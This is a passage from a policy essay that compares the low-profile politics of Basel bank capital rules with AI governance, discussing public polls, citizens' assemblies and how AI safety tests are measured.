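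The last two rows differ because the agencies changed several rules together. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) found that the Basel part would still raise requirements slightly for the largest banks, but that other changes would more than offset the increase. One of these would cut the average surcharge on the eight systemically important American banks from 2.7% to 2.3% of risk-weighted assets. According to Orrick (2026), the surcharge formula would also track economic growth, so a bank that grew only as fast as the economy would not face a higher surcharge. Orrick also reports that requirements would fall by 5.2% for medium-sized banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* puts the 4.8% at about $42.1 billion.

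The agencies said capital in the banking system would "modestly decrease" but remain far above its level before the financial crisis (OCC 2026). On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026).

Banks were still asking for changes, though bankers and lawyers no longer expected big ones in the final text. One dispute concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, which currently need no capital. Under the proposal, a bank would treat 10% of the unused amount as if it had already lent it. For a customer with $10,000 of unused credit, the bank would count $1,000 as lent and, at a 100% risk weight and an 8% capital ratio, need $80 of capital. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks warned they would offer less credit, and that regulators replied that a bank in a crisis might not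 use its right to cancel.

The banks won after the subject became prominent, which seems to contradict Culpepper. The most likely explanation is that it became prominent in Washington without becoming important to voters. A football advertisement shows that somebody wanted viewers to care about bank capital, but there is no sign that they did. The banks also set the terms of the argument by presenting the rule as a threat to household budgets at a time of high prices. They were trying to win over the public, as the Chamber of Commerce needed to do in Smith's study. The biggest change came after an election that was hardly about banking, when a new president's appointees took over.

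Every version of the 2023 proposal has kept one requirement, that banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size count most unrealised gains and losses. According to the Congressional Research Service, this raises their required capital by 2.6% before the other changes reduce it. It was the requirement that responded to a recent and easily understood failure.

### Delays in London and Brussels

The American fight also delayed the rules in other countries. The European Union postponed its market-risk rules from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. Britain first planned to apply the whole package from January 2025 and, after three postponements, settled on January 2027. The Bank of England cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for the last postponement. A trading desk can move from London to New York more easily than a mortgage business can, so neither Brussels nor London wanted to require more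 capital of its banks than Washington would require of American ones.

The 1988 accord was supposed to solve this problem for strict countries. Everyone had agreed on the text in 2017, but governments still waited to see what the largest market, the United States, would do. The committee's leaders could press the Americans only by objecting in public. Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, a page of headlines on the committee, records that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then its chair, attacked "flimsy" criticisms of Basel III and warned that delays would divert resources from new risks. His successor, Erik Thedéen, warned against loosening the rules for short-term gain.

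### Objections to rule by committee

The Basel Committee's members are unelected and agree on a text abroad. When a legislature or the public sees a draft law, officials can present it as an international commitment that one country can't reopen. In National Review's *The Basel Committee Has Outlived Its Usefulness*, Thomas Hoenig, a former American bank regulator, and Dan Katz, a former Treasury adviser, object that domestic regulators use the committee's pronouncements to promote their own agendas and as "a shield to avoid accountability".

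Hoenig and Katz also accuse the committee of straying into climate policy and of writing rules so complicated that banks can exploit them. Silicon Valley Bank lost its money on government-backed bonds that Basel's risk weights treated as safe. The article wrongly dates the committee to the aftermath of the global financial crisis, more than three decades too late. It proposes that each country set simple, strict standards for any bank operating on its territory. But countries did more or less that before 1988, and the result was the unequal competition that the accord was meant to end. A country with a small market would also have trouble imposing its own standard on foreign banks, though one with a large market could do so.

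Poorer countries have an older complaint, that the committee's standards spread across the world while its members, until 2009, came only from the Group of Ten and a few other rich European countries. The 1988 accord gave a loan to a bank outside the OECD a 20% weight if it lasted a year or less and a 100% weight if it lasted longer. A foreign bank that lent $100 million to a Thai bank therefore needed $1.6 million of capital for a one-year loan and $8 million for a two-year loan. This encouraged banks in countries like Thailand to borrow for short periods, and in 1997 foreign lenders refused to renew many of those loans. Thailand's short-term debt had other causes, including its fixed exchange rate, but the country had no representative on the committee to point out the danger. In 2009 the committee admitted Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Africa and several others, but not Thailand,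 which still has no seat.

Defenders of the committee reply that its public consultations make the process more open than critics suggest, and that national regulators then hold their own. The quality of the work also matters, because a legislature could hardly write a formula for loan losses.

The best argument for keeping public attention low is that elections give politicians a reason to weaken capital rules. Requiring banks to hold more capital brings immediate complaints from banks and borrowers, while the benefit comes in a crisis that may be ten years away and under a different government. Politicians who face an election every few years therefore have a reason to loosen the rules in a boom, when banks most need to build up capital. Officials with long terms and an internationally agreed text can resist that pressure. The American experience supports this argument. In less than three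 years, the estimated change in capital for the largest banks went from a rise of 19% to a fall of 4.8%, while the Basel Committee's text stayed the same.

However, consultation doesn't guarantee accountability. A bank can pay specialists to answer a long technical paper, but few other people have the time, which is Culpepper's point about expertise. The American reversal can also look democratic, because voters chose a president whose appointees changed the rule, though Congress voted for neither version.

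Low attention gave the committee time to agree and helped its standards spread, but it also left those standards with few defenders. Almost nobody outside the industry had ever had a reason to learn what a capital ratio was, so when the banks advertised their case to football viewers, there was no public support for the standards to counter it.

### AI is already loud

AI developers and officials work under more public attention than the financial regulators did. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

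| Poll | What people agreed with | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | AI companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | AI companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
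| AP-NORC, late September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, early October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were conducted about a week apart and differ by 22 points, probably in large part because Quinnipiac mentioned safety in the question. The polls therefore can't show whether concern rose over the year, although the Fox News figure shows that most registered voters were already uneasy before the summer's incidents.

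The polls also don't measure salience as Culpepper defines it, which is importance relative to other issues. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote entirely on the cost of housing. The actions of people and politicians are better evidence. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in September, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had attacked the Trump administration's resistance to AI regulation in the midterm elections. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". The Eunews opinion article *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts the episode and adds that European technology shares fell by around 2% on the Monday after Amodei called for a slower pace. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back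 an international slowdown, whereas no comparable group of bankers ever asked for higher capital requirements.

The banking industry spoke out publicly to stop a rule, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the heads of companies that would have to follow any rules on it.

### The case for a low-attention route

Some people would still prefer officials to work out of sight as much as possible, and they have reasonable grounds. In public, leaders often describe AI as a race, and a leader who has done so will find it hard to accept a limit without appearing to lose. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Technical officials from the two countries could compare test methods without either president having to explain a concession.

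*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, helps to show when this would work. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace AI development or to race, and score the results as follows (the numbers are invented).

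| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Each side therefore needs good reason to believe that the other is keeping to the agreement, but doesn't have to force it to. Officials who quietly checked each other's developers could provide that reason.

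The comparison depends on valuing racing alone at 3. If it were worth 5, the country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and reassurance wouldn't help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Trump's remark implies the opposite, and officials who meet in private can't settle that disagreement for him.

A quiet route might also keep AI safety from becoming a party issue. In the CBS poll, Democrats were 27 points more likely than Republicans to want companies to stop or slow down. A rule that voters associate with one party could disappear when the other wins, as the 2023 capital proposal did. Officials can also move faster when no minister is looking for a political advantage. The FSB, for example, quickly revised its guidance on AI agents, although the guidance wasn't binding.

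### The case against it

One objection is that Culpepper's premises describe AI even better than banking, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington. It argues that at every stage one side has been organised and the public has not.

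The AI companies aren't united, as their split over the EU's code of practice showed, and this limits their power. But they share an interest in protecting trade secrets and in staying free to decide when to release a model. Rules on those subjects are the most likely to weaken if nobody outside the industry follows the drafts.

Central bankers could work out of public view because legislatures had already given them power over banks. Only Congress can give the American testing centre similar power over AI developers, which requires politicians to take an interest. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. It also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI safeguards more than they trusted either the federal government or the industry. That trust is encouraging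 for a technical body, provided people can see that it is independent.

Secrecy would also make the eventual public dispute worse. AI incidents already make front-page news, so a quiet agreement between officials and developers would probably come to light after the next one, and critics could reasonably ask what else the officials had agreed to. The capital rules lasted for decades before anyone ran advertisements against them, but an AI standard might face a similar campaign within months.

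### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Landemore would instead give the decision to the public through a citizens' assembly. This is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot so that they resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland and France have both used such assemblies. Landemore and Tang argue that countries in the AI race need a way to verify what others are doing and a witness they all find credible, because evaluators who are chosen by the developers and judge models against the developers' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a global assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

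Landemore's fuller plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* has three stages, so that a quick, imperfect answer is available before a slower, better one.

| Stage | Method | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Within months | Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and models draft a statement | Users don't represent everyone, and a few companies control the models |
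| Next | People from around the world discuss the draft online with one another, with AI moderators | Harder to organise |
| Over several years | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, report to a global assembly that can change or replace the draft | Slow, and needs governments' support |

There are small precedents for consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a model from roughly 1,000 Americans, and the model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard version. In 2022 Meta ran online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But Landemore also cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent in any of those countries, so a summary written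 by a model could distort what people had said.

The global assembly's final text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. Basel standards are not legally binding either, but the officials who agree them can turn them into regulation at home. The assembly would lack such officials, though it would have a much better claim to speak for the public. It would also be easier to ask the assembly what AI is for than how fast a particular company should train its next model.

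A local example shows more clearly what an assembly can do with a technical subject. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The mayor feared a plague, and scientists took both sides in public. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who held hearings for months. They allowed the research with safeguards close to those that scientists had proposed at a conference in Asilomar, California, the year before. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, though the nearby universities surely contributed a lot. Unlike any AI assembly, the city could enforce its decision and did not fear that a rival would build a more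 dangerous laboratory first.

### Can measurement stay quiet?

One compromise is to let the public argue about how much risk to accept and leave specialists to work out how to measure it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports that division, arguing that an assembly can develop good norms about safety and responsibility but is badly suited to investigating a technical incident. Members would lack the specialist knowledge, and the details they needed might be dangerous to share.

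Bank capital suggests that such a division may not last. The Congressional Research Service explains that regulators can change required capital by changing either the ratio or how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and a ratio of 8% needs $8 billion in capital. Regulators could reduce that to $7.6 billion by cutting the ratio to 7.6%, or by changing the calculation so that the same loans count as $95 billion. Most of the recent American proposals change the calculation. Banks also fought hard over how to measure unused credit lines, because the answer would cost them money.

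AI tests involve similar choices. If a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 10% of single attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Whether the model counts as dangerous may therefore depend on how many attempts and which tools the testers allow. The network of AI institutes can discuss this calmly now because nothing happens to a developer whose model does badly. If a bad result delayed a release by three months, the developer's lawyers would dispute the number of attempts.

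Even then, some of the work could probably stay quiet, such as comparing test methods, checking one another's results and agreeing on a format for incident reports. It would help to settle the test methods before anyone knows which models will fail, and to publish them with the reasons for choosing them so that outsiders can challenge them. Legislators could then set the level of risk that triggers a restriction and answer to voters for it.

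Even purely technical work needs access to the models, and that access depends on politics. Britain's AI Security Institute had not made any rules or blocked any releases when it temporarily lost early access to new American models in the autumn. A legal right to test would have protected its work better than a low profile did.
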